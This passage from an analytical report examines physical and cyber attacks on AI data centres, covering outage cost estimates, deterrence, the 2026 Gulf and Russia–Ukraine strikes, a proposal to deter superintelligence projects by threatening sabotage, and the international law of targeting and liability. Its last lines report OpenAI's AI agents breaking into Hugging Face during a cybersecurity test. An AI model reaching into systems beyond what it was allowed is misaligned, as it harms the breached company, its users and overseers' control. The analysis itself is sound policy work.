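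As models get cheaper, so do substitutes for them. A clinic could keep a small open model on its own computer and use it when the better model abroad is unavailable. The small model might be slower or make more mistakes, but the clinic would not depend on anyone else's spare chips to run it.

The loss of a single site will probably do little harm to other countries, as long as its users can go elsewhere and are legally allowed to. The evidence for this is a much weaker guide to an attack that stops most of one leading AI company's chips, since nothing like that has happened yet.

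### What a large outage might cost

Published estimates of the losses from a major digital failure range from under $1 billion to $16 trillion. They differ mostly because researchers made different assumptions about what would stop and for how long, and differed in whose losses they counted.

In 2018, Lloyd's and the risk-modelling company AIR Worldwide published a well-known estimate, described in Cranford's *Cloud failure could cost U.S. economy $15 billion, says report*. The insurance broker Guy Carpenter and the modelling company CyberCube made another the following year, according to Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019). *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risk Scenarios* (Eling, Elvedi and Falco, 2023) runs six widely discussed scenarios through a single model, in which disruption in one industry reduces output in others. Lloyd's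 (2023) estimated the effect of an attack on a major payment system. The most recent figures are for Britain and come from Parametrix (2026), which sells insurance against outages, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit.

| Source | What fails | Whose losses | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cranford, on the 2018 study | One of the top three cloud providers, for three to six days | The American economy | $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion |
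| Claims Journal, on the 2019 study | A major cloud provider, for a long time | American cyber insurers | $14.3 billion |
| Eling and colleagues | Six different cyber scenarios | Linked industries | $0.7 billion to $35 billion |
| Lloyd's | A major payment system | The world economy, over five years | $3.5 trillion |
| Parametrix | One Amazon region abroad, for 24 hours | British companies that use it directly | £650 million to £1 billion |

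The first two rows measure different losses, though their largest figures are similar. In the 2018 study, the whole economy loses up to $14.7 billion, of which insurers pay at most $2.8 billion. In the 2019 study, insurers alone lose $14.3 billion. eWeek's *Cloud Outage Could Cause $19 Billion in Losses, Lloyd's Estimates* gives a higher maximum for the 2018 study, presumably because it includes more of the margin of error.

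The trillion-dollar figure differs from the others because Lloyd's counted five years of lost output in every country after a failure that disrupts business worldwide. It is an average across three levels of severity, with losses ranging from $2.6 trillion to $16 trillion, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Cyberattack on major payment system could cause $3.5T loss, Lloyd's says* (2023). Lloyd's assumed that the attack had already succeeded, so the figure doesn't show how likely such a loss is.

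The Lloyd's scenario still helps show where losses would fall. The United States would lose $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion, so even if the payment system were American, more than two-thirds of the total loss would be abroad. Lloyd's adds in *Economic impact* that service economies are usually more exposed than those based on farming or heavy industry, because they rely more on computers.

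#### Britain's dependence on Dublin and Virginia

Parametrix estimates that a 24-hour failure of Amazon's Dublin region would cost British companies about £1 billion in revenue, and a failure of its Northern Virginia region about £650 million. These estimates are the closest to a direct measurement of losses abroad, because both regions are outside Britain. The real losses could be higher, since the figures leave out losses to the companies' customers and suppliers, or lower, if customers bought the same things a day later. Parametrix also has an interest in showing that outages are expensive.

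Parametrix announced that more than 60% of British companies depend on the cloud for critical functions. Computer Weekly's *UK's largest businesses dangerously exposed to cloud outages* reports from the same study that only 11% do, or 64% when companies are weighted by revenue. The second version is much more plausible, because Britain has millions of tiny businesses. A short failure in Dublin would leave most British companies unaffected but disrupt many of the largest.

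The British loss also looks large beside the 2018 estimate for America, which works out at about $2.4 billion a day. A billion pounds is a little over half of that, but Britain's economy today is about a fifth as big as America's was then. Companies use the cloud more than they did in 2018, but the two studies' methods differ too much to tell how much of the gap that explains.

#### Real outages and AI

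Losses from real failures have mostly been nearer the bottom of these ranges. CyberCube estimated that Amazon's October 2025 outage would cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million, probably towards the lower end. Insured losses understate the total, though. The outage lasted 15 to 16 hours, and most policies had waiting periods of 8 to 12 hours, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M*. A company with a ten-hour waiting period could claim for only about a third of the outage.

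A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 caused more than $5 billion in American losses, according to an estimate cited in Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD outages*. The update crashed Windows computers in many companies at once, so there was no healthy site to switch to. Most data centre outages leave other sites working.

All these figures are for ordinary computing. CyberCube's *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting* urged people who model insurance losses to start including AI, which suggests most don't yet.

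Jabbour cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise world output by 1.3% to 4% over the next decade. World output is about $120 trillion a year, or $330 billion a day. If those gains had already arrived and all AI stopped working, the world would lose, very roughly, $4 billion to $13 billion a day. The largest site has at most 7% of the world's AI computing power, and 7% of that loss is $300 million to $900 million a day, divided among all the countries that use the site.

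If AI services suddenly stopped, the loss could exceed the gains from AI, because companies can't return to their old methods immediately. Suppose a hospital had let some of its radiologists go because a model read most of its scans. If it lost the model, it would for a while be able to treat fewer patients than before it had the model.

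## Do consequences abroad deter attacks or encourage them?

A government planning an attack may see losses in other countries as a cost to itself or as a way to put pressure on its enemy. Suppose country X could attack either of two data centres in an enemy's territory, at Eastport or Westport, and each attack would cause $100 million of losses abroad:

| Who bears the loss | Eastport | Westport |
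| --- | --- | --- |
| X and its allies | $60 million | $5 million |
| Neutral countries | $30 million | $15 million |
| The enemy's allies | $10 million | $80 million |

An attack on Eastport would mostly hurt X and its friends, while an attack on Westport would do the same total harm, but mostly to governments that might then push X's enemy to make peace. A large loss abroad could therefore either deter X from attacking or encourage it to.

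### When the attacker shares the damage

In 2017 the American political scientist Joseph Nye described the restraining effect, which he called entanglement. Two countries are entangled if a successful attack on one would also seriously harm the other. Nye was writing about cyberattacks, and he listed three other things that can discourage them: the threat of punishment, good defences and norms against hitting certain targets. Entanglement can deter an attack even if the victim has no defences and would never find out who was responsible, because the damage would reach the attacker anyway.

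Nye's example was a Chinese cyberattack on the American power grid, which would hurt China because the two economies depend on each other. He also gave a real case from 2009, when the Chinese army urged its government to sell some of the country's huge dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out how much this would cost China, and the government sided with the bank.

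Nye recognised several limits to this kind of deterrence. North Korea trades so little that it has little to lose. A small, precise attack may do the attacker no noticeable harm. Leaders also misjudge how much they stand to lose, as most of Europe's did in 1914, and different parts of a government may judge it differently. Nye thought, for example, that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and foreign ministry might accept quite different risks, and nine years later the Guards said they had attacked Amazon.

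Taiwan's chip plants are probably the AI facilities that a possible attacker, China, depends on most, because Chinese phone makers buy their chips. American export controls reduce this dependence, because a country that can't buy the most advanced AI chips loses less if the plant that makes them stops.

The opposite argument is that wide damage can be the purpose of an attack. A country that can't defeat its enemy's army may try to hurt the enemy's partners until they demand an end to the war. This works only if the partners have real influence over the enemy and would rather use it than help fight the attacker. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes Iran's strategy similarly, as answering military strength with economic pain.

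### Iran and the Gulf data centres

As in March, Iran cited Amazon's links to the American military to justify its attack in Bahrain on 21 July, saying the company provided cloud services for military intelligence, CNN reported. *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain* (2026), by the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, reports that the Guards also called the attack a response to American strikes on the construction site of a nuclear power plant at Darkhovin.

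Both reasons could be sincere, since retaliation would explain the timing and Amazon's military work would explain the choice of target. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. But the contract doesn't show that the Bahraini site did any military work, and outsiders can't easily check whether it did.

Neither reason mentions harm to other countries, so that motive is an inference, though a reasonable one. In their Modern War Institute article, Vogt and Kollars argue that the March strikes punished American companies and the local organisations that kept data with them, and threatened further punishment if Iran's demands were not met. Helima Croft, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, told CNN that the attacks undermined confidence in the Gulf as a place to invest in AI.

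Iran's threats are the best evidence for this view. Early in the war the Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they planned to strike, including some owned by Nvidia and Palantir. Iran later declared 18 large technology companies legitimate targets, including Meta, which is not one of the four companies on the Pentagon contract. A public list also gives the owners time to prepare, which makes more sense if Iran wants to frighten companies and their investors than if it only wants to destroy military computers.

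Economic entanglement did not stop Iran from attacking the Emirates, which had long been among its largest trading partners. Iran was already under heavy sanctions and American and Israeli attack, so one more damaged relationship may have seemed a small loss.

The sites also held little that Iran's friends relied on. CNN reports that the Gulf states pledged more than $2 trillion in AI-related investment with the United States, which required them to give up equivalent Chinese technology. China is Iran's most important oil customer, so Iran would have risked angering Beijing by hitting buildings where Chinese companies ran their own services. The American condition may therefore have removed one reason for Iran to leave Gulf data centres alone.

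It is much harder to tell whether the pressure worked. The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire in June, but Iran had also closed the Strait of Hormuz and attacked refineries, and both probably mattered far more than the strikes on data centres. According to CNN, the United States retaliated for those strikes by attacking an Iranian data centre.

### Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine's strikes on each other fit neither argument well. Each side gave reasons that concerned only the other, and the losses in Central Asia look like a side effect.

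Russia's Defence Ministry said in late September that its drones had hit data centres in Kyiv that provided internet to the Ukrainian army, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). It joked that the strikes had put soldiers on a "digital detox". Moscow also said its targets handled military intelligence, but *The Next Battlefield May Be the Data Centre Down the Road* (Nhamo, 2026) points out that it gave no evidence. One of these strikes took several television channels off the air, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

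Others infer a broader aim. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks the Kremlin was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after setbacks on the battlefield. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026) reports the institute's view that the strikes were meant to weaken Ukraine's economy. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, who is not a neutral judge of Russian motives, said Russia wanted to terrorise civilians.

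By 8 October Russia had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). Ukraine hit Yandex's site at Sasovo that day. President Zelensky told reporters, "We always respond in kind," and when they asked about Yandex, he said Ukraine had responded to the Russians, according to Hyatt's *'We always respond in kind'* (2026).

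Retaliation is probably not the whole explanation. Ukraine had already struck a data centre in the Russian-occupied town of Prymorsk in February. Militarnyi's *Unmanned Systems Forces Strike Invaders’ Data Center and Airbase* (2026) reports that Ukraine's drone forces said hitting such infrastructure disrupted Russian command and logistics. Benson sees the October strikes as part of a wider Ukrainian campaign against infrastructure that Russia's largest businesses need. That is also an inference, but Ukraine's earlier attacks on oil refineries and online retailers' warehouses support it.

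Nhamo notes that the data centre at Sasovo occupied part of a machine-tool factory, and that Ukraine may have been aiming at the factory. Zelensky's answer and the strikes on two more Yandex sites over the next three days make this less likely.

#### Did the outages abroad change anything?

The taxi failures in Central Asia were public knowledge by the evening of 11 October. According to Associated Press, Ukraine hit a data centre and AI hub belonging to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, on 14 October and the site serving VKontakte on 18 October. So the losses in neutral countries did not stop the campaign. Nothing published suggests that Ukraine chose targets with fewer foreign users after Vladimir, though it may have.

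Ukraine had little reason to hold back, because the countries it depends on for weapons and money lost almost nothing. By contrast, President Trump blamed Ukraine's attacks on Russian refineries for higher world oil prices, although the war with Iran was the main cause. Ukraine needs American air-defence missiles, so Trump's displeasure could hurt it far more than complaints from passengers in Almaty.

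The outages gave Ukraine little leverage either. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan can't do much to change Russian policy, and their governments could have blamed Ukraine as easily as Russia.

Retaliation doesn't seem to have deterred Russia. By 13 October the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty was presenting new strikes on data centres in Kyiv as revenge for the attack on Yandex.

Ukraine keeps critical data on servers in allied European countries, according to the Associated Press, so Russia would have to attack those countries to destroy it. Many of those countries are in NATO, and the threat of war with NATO is a much stronger deterrent than lost trade. Russia, by contrast, requires companies to store data inside Russia, so Ukraine can attack those servers without attacking another country.

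#### O'Brien's case for data centres as targets

In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, Phillips O'Brien (2026), who studies military strategy, calls the Yandex strikes some of the most interesting of Ukraine's long-range campaign. He expects many more attacks on data centres. He thinks armies will from now on regard them as effective and legitimate targets, and that states will also attack them in conflicts short of war.

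One of his reasons is that such strikes can affect information warfare, the struggle to shape what people in warring and neutral countries believe. He considers this struggle far more important than tanks. He also takes a Russian campaign to present the strikes as unimportant as a sign that Moscow is worried. This is weak evidence, since Russia would want to play down the damage however bad it was. The disrupted payments and postponed court hearings inside Russia are better evidence for his view.

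O'Brien's argument doesn't depend on harm abroad. An attacker may ignore the harm to other countries if a strike does enough damage in the enemy's own.

### Threatening to sabotage a dangerous AI project

The strikes of 2026 were part of wars that had started for other reasons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) instead discuss possible attacks meant to stop a rival from building a particular kind of AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

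Their argument has five steps:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would endanger every other state. If its owner kept control of it, the owner could dominate them. If the owner lost control, nobody would be safe.
2. Rival states would therefore rather disable such a project than let it finish.
3. They could find out about it, because satellites can see large data centres and spies can get into AI companies.
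4. They could disrupt it more easily than its owner could protect it. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. The project could cost several hundred billion dollars and would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff.
5. A government that understands all this expects its project to fail, so it doesn't make a bid for dominance.

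Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this standoff. They hope it will buy time and give states a reason to accept inspections, but they don't want it to last for decades.

Hendrycks and colleagues also set conditions to keep sabotage from turning into a wider war. They want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, from spying to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally physical strikes, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of an invasion. They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, but they still want large AI sites to be far from cities. They also want AI chips kept away from terrorists and reckless regimes, because the threat of sabotage restrains only governments that weigh the consequences.

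For users abroad, the most important condition is that states distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. A state could demand inspections of its rival's sites, under threat of sabotage, and then leave alone any that only answered customers' questions. The inspectors could be AI systems that report only whether a site follows the rules, without revealing its secrets.

States should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. The war in the Gulf is instead encouraging states to fortify them. Emirati officials are considering underground data halls for protection from Iran, but under this scheme a rival of the United States could see a buried AI campus as preparation for a bid for dominance.

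### Objections and replies

Analysts at RAND objected soon after publication that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage would come before the other side had attacked anyone. The penalty is also much smaller, because the sabotaged country would lose an AI project rather than its cities.

A rough calculation shows why the size of the penalty matters. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and success would be worth $10 trillion to the government behind it. If sabotage stops the project with probability s and has no other cost, the expected gain in billions of dollars is:

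(1 − s) × 10,000 − 100

This is positive unless s is at least 99%, so the threat deters the government only if sabotage is almost certain to work. If a sabotaged project also brought further punishment worth $1 trillion, a 90% chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter it.

Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that their scheme does include further punishment. Its most severe steps of escalation are attacks on many data centres and threats to targets unrelated to AI. They also describe sabotage as an additional danger for states that could already destroy each other with nuclear weapons. But punishment on that scale would cause much larger losses in other countries than stopping one project would.

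Another objection, raised by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold in 2025, is that rivals might miss a real bid for superintelligence or mistake harmless work for one. The threat is useless against a project that rivals don't detect, and a false alarm could start a needless conflict. The proposal calls for inspections so that states need not rely on spying alone. Inspections would help if rivals agreed to them, but they would have to admit inspectors to the sites that hold their most valuable secrets. AI companies are also trying to improve their security against foreign states, and the measures that prevent theft would make it harder for rivals to spy on what the companies are building.

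States would also have to agree on when a project becomes dangerous. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, has argued that the threat needs earlier and clearer limits, because a state that waits until AI is rapidly improving itself may act too late. An earlier limit would reduce that risk but put more sites under threat, including ordinary ones with customers abroad.

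Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the idea in a later reply as the best option available, as the original paper had. The paper argues that a voluntary pause would fail because armies want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that the others had stopped. It also argues that a race for dominance would provoke sabotage anyway. These are fair criticisms of the alternatives, but they don't show that a threat of sabotage would work.

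### When the target also serves other countries

The Yandex strikes suggest that a physical attack on a site that runs both AI training and other services could do almost the reverse of what Hendrycks and colleagues want. Yandex says its training supercomputers survived, while passengers in other countries lost taxi service. Ukraine wasn't trying to stop a dangerous AI project, though, so this is not a direct test.

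Building data centres in remote places would expose fewer people to explosions and fires, but it wouldn't reduce the harm abroad. A hospital in another country loses the same service whether the data centre it relies on is in a city or a desert.

Even sabotage that affected only training could reduce service abroad. Suppose an AI company has 100 units of computing power and, as OpenAI did in 2025, uses about half for its customers. Sabotage disables 30 of the 50 training units. The company then moves 20 units from customer service to training:

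| | Before | After sabotage | After the company moves chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Customers | 50 | 50 | 30 |

The project slows by only 20%, while customers lose 40% of the computing power that served them. A company or government that believed it was close to superintelligence might well accept that trade.

Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in covert sabotage, because attacks that leave few signs cause less diplomatic trouble. But if the damaged model still seems good enough to sell, the company may release it, and a bank or clinic in a neutral country could rely on it without knowing it was damaged.

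The effects of sabotage would be easiest to contain at a site that only trains models, because an attack there would delay the next model without interrupting current services.

### What would have to be true

Whether losses abroad restrain an attacker depends on who owns the site, where it stands and who uses it. The table gives the most favourable conditions for each argument:

| Argument | Ownership | Location | Use |
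| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Losses abroad restrain the attacker | The attacker's own companies or its allies' have a large stake | A country the attacker can't afford to offend | The attacker or its allies rely on the site and have no substitute |
| Losses abroad encourage the attacker | Companies from the enemy or its partners | Within the attacker's reach, in a country with influence over the enemy | Many users in partner countries, few in the attacker's |
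| A threat of sabotage deters a project and stays contained | The rival state, or a company it can control | The rival's own territory, far from cities | Training only, and inspectors can confirm it |

Amazon's Gulf sites in March nearly fit the second row of the table. An American company owned them, Iranian drones could reach them, and their users were mostly in countries friendly to the United States.

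The largest American AI sites are harder to place in the table. Their customers live all over the world, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. If China disabled one of these sites, Americans and users in countries such as India, Brazil and Japan would directly lose service. The attack would affect China mainly through trade, financial markets and the anger of those countries' governments. That might be enough to restrain China in peacetime, but Iran's strikes on its neighbours suggest that such consequences are a much weaker deterrent once a war has begun.

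Site owners can change some of the conditions that determine whether sabotage stays contained, but they may not want the conditions that would contain it. If a developer moves its customers' work out of a training site, it removes the foreign users whose losses might have made a rival hesitate to attack. A developer that fears attack therefore has a reason to keep training and customers' work in the same building, and a rival's inspectors would then find machines training models alongside machines handling hospitals' requests.

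## Which laws apply, and what can the affected states do?

In a war, a data centre that serves both an army and foreign hospitals can become a lawful target. Most of the relevant law developed to deal with damage at a particular place, so it offers much more to the country where a facility stands than to countries that relied on it from a distance.

### When armies may attack a shared data centre

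The law of armed conflict binds both sides once states are fighting, whoever started it. It divides all objects into military objectives, which armies may attack, and civilian objects, which they may not. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets two conditions for a military objective. The object must make "an effective contribution to military action", and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" at the time. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty, as the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* notes. Iran, Israel and the United States are not, but the same definition binds them as customary law, which comes from states' general practice.

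International law has no category for "dual-use" sites, the common term for sites with both military and civilian users, as Hathaway, Khan and Revkin point out in *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War*. A site that meets both conditions is a military objective, and any other site is civilian.

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies the conditions to the March strikes. The particular building has to be serving enemy forces, or be about to, for example by storing intelligence or running military AI, so Amazon's contract with the Pentagon is not enough. No public evidence shows that the Gulf sites did this. The Pentagon generally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on Pentagon premises, which makes military use of the Gulf sites less likely. But armies also want computing power close to the fighting, because distance delays an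 AI model's answers.

An attacker must establish that a site is a military target before striking it, and must treat the site as civilian if in doubt. Iranian state television said that the Guards struck "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but the law requires that identification before a strike. Vincent Boulanin, a specialist in military technology, told Euronews (2026) that the target was very likely purely civilian and the strike therefore unlawful. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) is more cautious about the facts but also finds that the public record does not establish a military use.

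The timing of an attack on an AI site also matters. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in their air campaign against Iran, and Anthropic had built Claude partly in a large Amazon data centre. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard, told The Intercept that a site's status depends on how it is being used when the bomb hits. Having trained the model in the past doesn't make the site a lawful target, but refining it for current military operations could.

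Ukraine said it hit Yandex in retaliation, which is hard to justify under these rules because the 1977 treaty forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would have to show that each of the three sites helped Russian forces. Yandex's importance to the Russian economy would not be enough, except perhaps under an American view that industries that pay for the enemy's war can be targets. Most other states reject that view.

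The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* warns about similar reasoning in Ukraine's 21 strikes on a Russian online retailer. A warehouse that passes on drone parts may be a lawful target, but the company's economic importance doesn't make its other warehouses lawful targets. Russia would likewise have to show that each data centre it hit in Kyiv served the Ukrainian army.

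### How an attacker has to weigh civilian harm

Attacking a military objective can still be unlawful. The proportionality rule, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) states it, forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage are excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Lawyers judge the decision to attack by what a reasonable commander could have known beforehand. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as choosing a weapon or a time of day that endangers fewer civilians.

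States disagree about whether an attacker must count damage to civilian servers in a data centre that the military also uses. The United States and Israel treat the whole centre as a single military objective, so in their view the attacker can ignore that damage. The Red Cross says the attacker has to count it. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* goes further and assesses the building, the servers and the data separately.

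Backups can make an attack harder or easier to justify, depending on whose data they protect. If an army has copies of its data elsewhere, destroying one site gives the attacker less advantage and so justifies less civilian harm. But good civilian backups reduce the expected harm, which makes the attack easier to justify.

Indirect harm counts if it leads to death, injury or physical damage that the attacker could foresee. A patient's death because a hospital lost its computer systems counts, but inconvenience doesn't. Just Security's analysis gives the example of people in Dubai who couldn't reach their bank accounts, which would count only if it led to something like severe hunger. Under this test, the disruption to stranded passengers in Almaty would count for almost nothing, as would most of the financial losses from an outage. It is unsettled whether a loss of service can ever count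 in itself.

#### Harm in neutral countries

*Scenario 28*, from the CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia that works with NATO, considers malware aimed at an enemy's command system that may also ruin computers at universities in a neutral country. Under one view of the proportionality rule, the attacker weighs only harm in the countries at war. The rule permits some civilian harm, and supporters of this view don't want it to permit such harm in countries at peace. Under the other view, which seems to have more support, the attacker weighs all foreseeable harm, wherever it occurs.

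#### Lost data

Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, compared governments' published positions on two related questions:

| Question | Yes | No | Undecided or unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can disabling a system without physical damage be an attack in the legal sense? | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Is data an object that the law protects? | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Most governments have not answered either question. The answers matter because the proportionality rule covers only attacks, which the treaty defines as acts of violence.

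Biggio and Kastelic imagine malware that wipes two data centres, one with military programs and one with social security records, without breaking anything. If a government answers no to both questions, it does not consider this an attack. The attacker then has a general duty to take care to spare civilians, but doesn't have to weigh the lost records against the military gain. An attacker who used a drone to burn a few servers would face stricter rules. If a government answers yes, the attacker has to weigh the loss of the civilian records. If wiping only the military programs gives a similar advantage to bombing the building, the attacker may also have to do that instead.

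#### A site serving three countries

Take the data centre in country A that reads X-rays for hospitals in B and C, and suppose that A's own hospitals use it too. Country X is at war with A, while B and C are neutral. A's army rents some of the machines to choose targets for its missiles, so the site is a military objective. X expects an attack to kill two night staff and stop the site for ten days. That would leave 100,000 scans unread in A, 230,000 in B and 70,000 in C. If one unread scan in 10,000 leads to a death, the total depends on what X has to count:

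| What X counts | Expected civilian deaths |
| --- | --- |
| Direct harm only | 2 |
| Direct and indirect harm in A | 12 |
| Direct and indirect harm everywhere | 42 |

No formula determines whether these deaths are justified. X might be able to justify even 42 deaths if the strike would stop a missile attack on its capital, but might not be able to justify two if A's army could move its work to another site within minutes.

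X also only has to count the harm it could foresee. It probably doesn't know that C's law forbids hospitals there from using another site. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) advises technology companies to publicise the civilian harm that an attack would cause, because attackers are legally obliged to consider it. That could protect the hospitals if X cares about the law. But if X wants B and C to put pressure on A, it can use the same announcement to choose which site to attack.

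B and C may have a separate complaint under the law of neutrality, which protects countries that stay out of a war. CCDCOE concludes that the malware in its scenario would probably break that law, because the harm in the neutral country was foreseeable and more than trivial. Costa Rica says that warring states must avoid cyber operations likely to damage digital infrastructure in neutral countries, and France takes a similar position.

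But these positions concern damage to machines in the neutral country. In B and C, every machine still works, and the hospitals get no reply from A. The complaint B and C can make is therefore weaker, and so is any that Kazakhstan might make to Ukraine about its taxis.

### Attacks outside war

If a state's hackers disable a data centre in peacetime, the law of armed conflict doesn't apply. Many governments say that such an operation violates the sovereignty of the country where the data centre is located. Britain doesn't accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. In its view, a hostile operation breaks international law only if it violates another rule, for example by coercing a government over something it is entitled to decide for itself. Under either view, a country that used the data centre but didn't host it would struggle to show that the hackers had violated its rights.

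A country may also be responsible for attacks that it didn't carry out. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid them, but it found in 1949 that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. It said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights, and it ordered Albania to pay compensation.

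Under this principle, a country would have to act if it learned that criminals were attacking a foreign data centre from servers on its soil, but it would not have to watch every server. This would help victims, because they would need to prove only that the government knew and did nothing, which is easier than proving that it ordered the attack. Governments disagree on whether the principle is binding law for cyberattacks or only good practice.

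In 2015 the United Nations endorsed eleven norms for responsible behaviour in cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public, and they should respond when another state asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure. Hickey and colleagues note that the norms are not binding. The norms also let each state decide which infrastructure is critical. The X-ray site might be more important to B than to A, but A would normally decide whether to list it as critical. A permanent UN forum on these questions began work in 2026. Countries such as B could raise the problem there, though the forum has no power to settle a dispute.

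#### Proving who did it

A state is responsible for what its own agencies do, and for what private hackers do on its instructions or under its control. Proving either can take a long time. The American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya only in February 2018, more than seven months after it spread, and Russia denied it. The companies that hold the technical evidence may be in several countries, and intelligence agencies may not want to reveal how they got their information.

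If a government can't show who was behind a breach, it can't lawfully take countermeasures, which are steps that would normally break international law but are allowed in response to another state's violation. It can still take unfriendly but legal steps, such as expelling diplomats or cutting aid. It is usually easier to prove who was responsible for a missile strike, and in the Gulf the Guards claimed responsibility.

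### What injured customers can claim

A customer's most obvious claim is against its own cloud provider, but a force majeure clause in the contract may excuse the provider. These clauses suspend a company's obligations when events beyond its control make them impossible to carry out. According to Hickey and colleagues, whether the clause protects the provider depends heavily on whether it names war. If it covers only unforeseeable events, the customer can argue that the danger was already obvious when they signed. That argument is much stronger for a Gulf contract signed in April 2026 than for one signed in 2019. Courts may also ask whether the provider did enough to limit the damage.

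Even a provider with no excuse for a failure may owe its customers little if its contract caps its liability. Delta Air Lines says the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 cost it around $500 million, but CrowdStrike's lawyers said its contract with Delta capped its liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued for gross negligence, partly to get around the cap, but a small business abroad could rarely afford to do the same.

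People without a contract are in a weaker position. A restaurant near an Almaty taxi rank may lose customers when the app fails, but many legal systems don't let people recover purely financial losses from someone they have no contract with. If they did, one outage could lead to claims from almost anyone.

#### Claims against the attacker

A private company rarely recovers war damage from the state that caused it. During the Spanish-American War of 1898, the American navy cut a British company's telegraph cables in Cuba, although Britain was neutral. In 1923 an international tribunal rejected the company's claim. It treated the cutting as a legitimate act of war, in part because the company had to carry Spanish government messages. Tech Policy Press' *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* concludes that claims over the 2026 strikes are highly unlikely to succeed for the same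 reason.

That may be too pessimistic about the law itself, because the precedent covers only legitimate acts of war, and the Gulf case is different if the sites did no military work. Amazon's bigger problem would be finding a court to hear its claim, since national courts generally refuse to judge another state's military actions.

States can create a special body for claims after a war. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a UN commission paid $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants, mostly from Iraq's oil income. People and companies from many countries could claim if their loss was direct. The Council of Europe's register of damage for Ukraine accepts only claims for damage inside Ukraine, so a Polish company that lost its service because of a Russian strike on Kyiv could not use it.

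#### Claims against the host country

A foreign owner may also have a claim against the country where its data centre stood. Many of the 2,660 investment agreements in force (Leeds Beckett University, 2026) promise foreign investments "full protection and security", which means reasonable care rather than a guarantee. Amazon would have to show, for example, that the government ignored warnings or left the site undefended when it could easily have defended it. The United States has such a treaty with Bahrain but not with the Emirates, and many treaties contain exceptions for national security. Customers gain nothing from such a claim, because the treaties protect investors.

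#### When an altered model causes harm

Liability is harder to determine if an intruder alters a model and the change harms people in several countries. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes a similar case without an intruder, in which a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open model and the chatbot gives patients false information. The patients can probably sue the local company, but it is unclear whether the American developer owes them anything. They also have to establish which country's courts can hear the case. Courts often apply the law of the place where the harm occurred, so a faulty model that injures patients in 30 countries could lead to cases under the laws of all 30.

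Tran looks at compensation schemes for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries as possible models. Under the European nuclear treaty, the plant's operator has to pay victims in all the member countries, up to a limit, whether or not it was at fault. Victims therefore know whom to sue and in which country. States setting up a similar scheme for AI would first have to decide whether the operator is the developer, the cloud company or the hospital that uses the model. The scheme might also not cover people harmed by a drone strike, since the nuclear treaty exempts operators from liability for accidents caused directly by war.

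### Several regulators for one break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Both companies are American, but developers in many countries rely on Hugging Face, and regulators on two continents took an interest.

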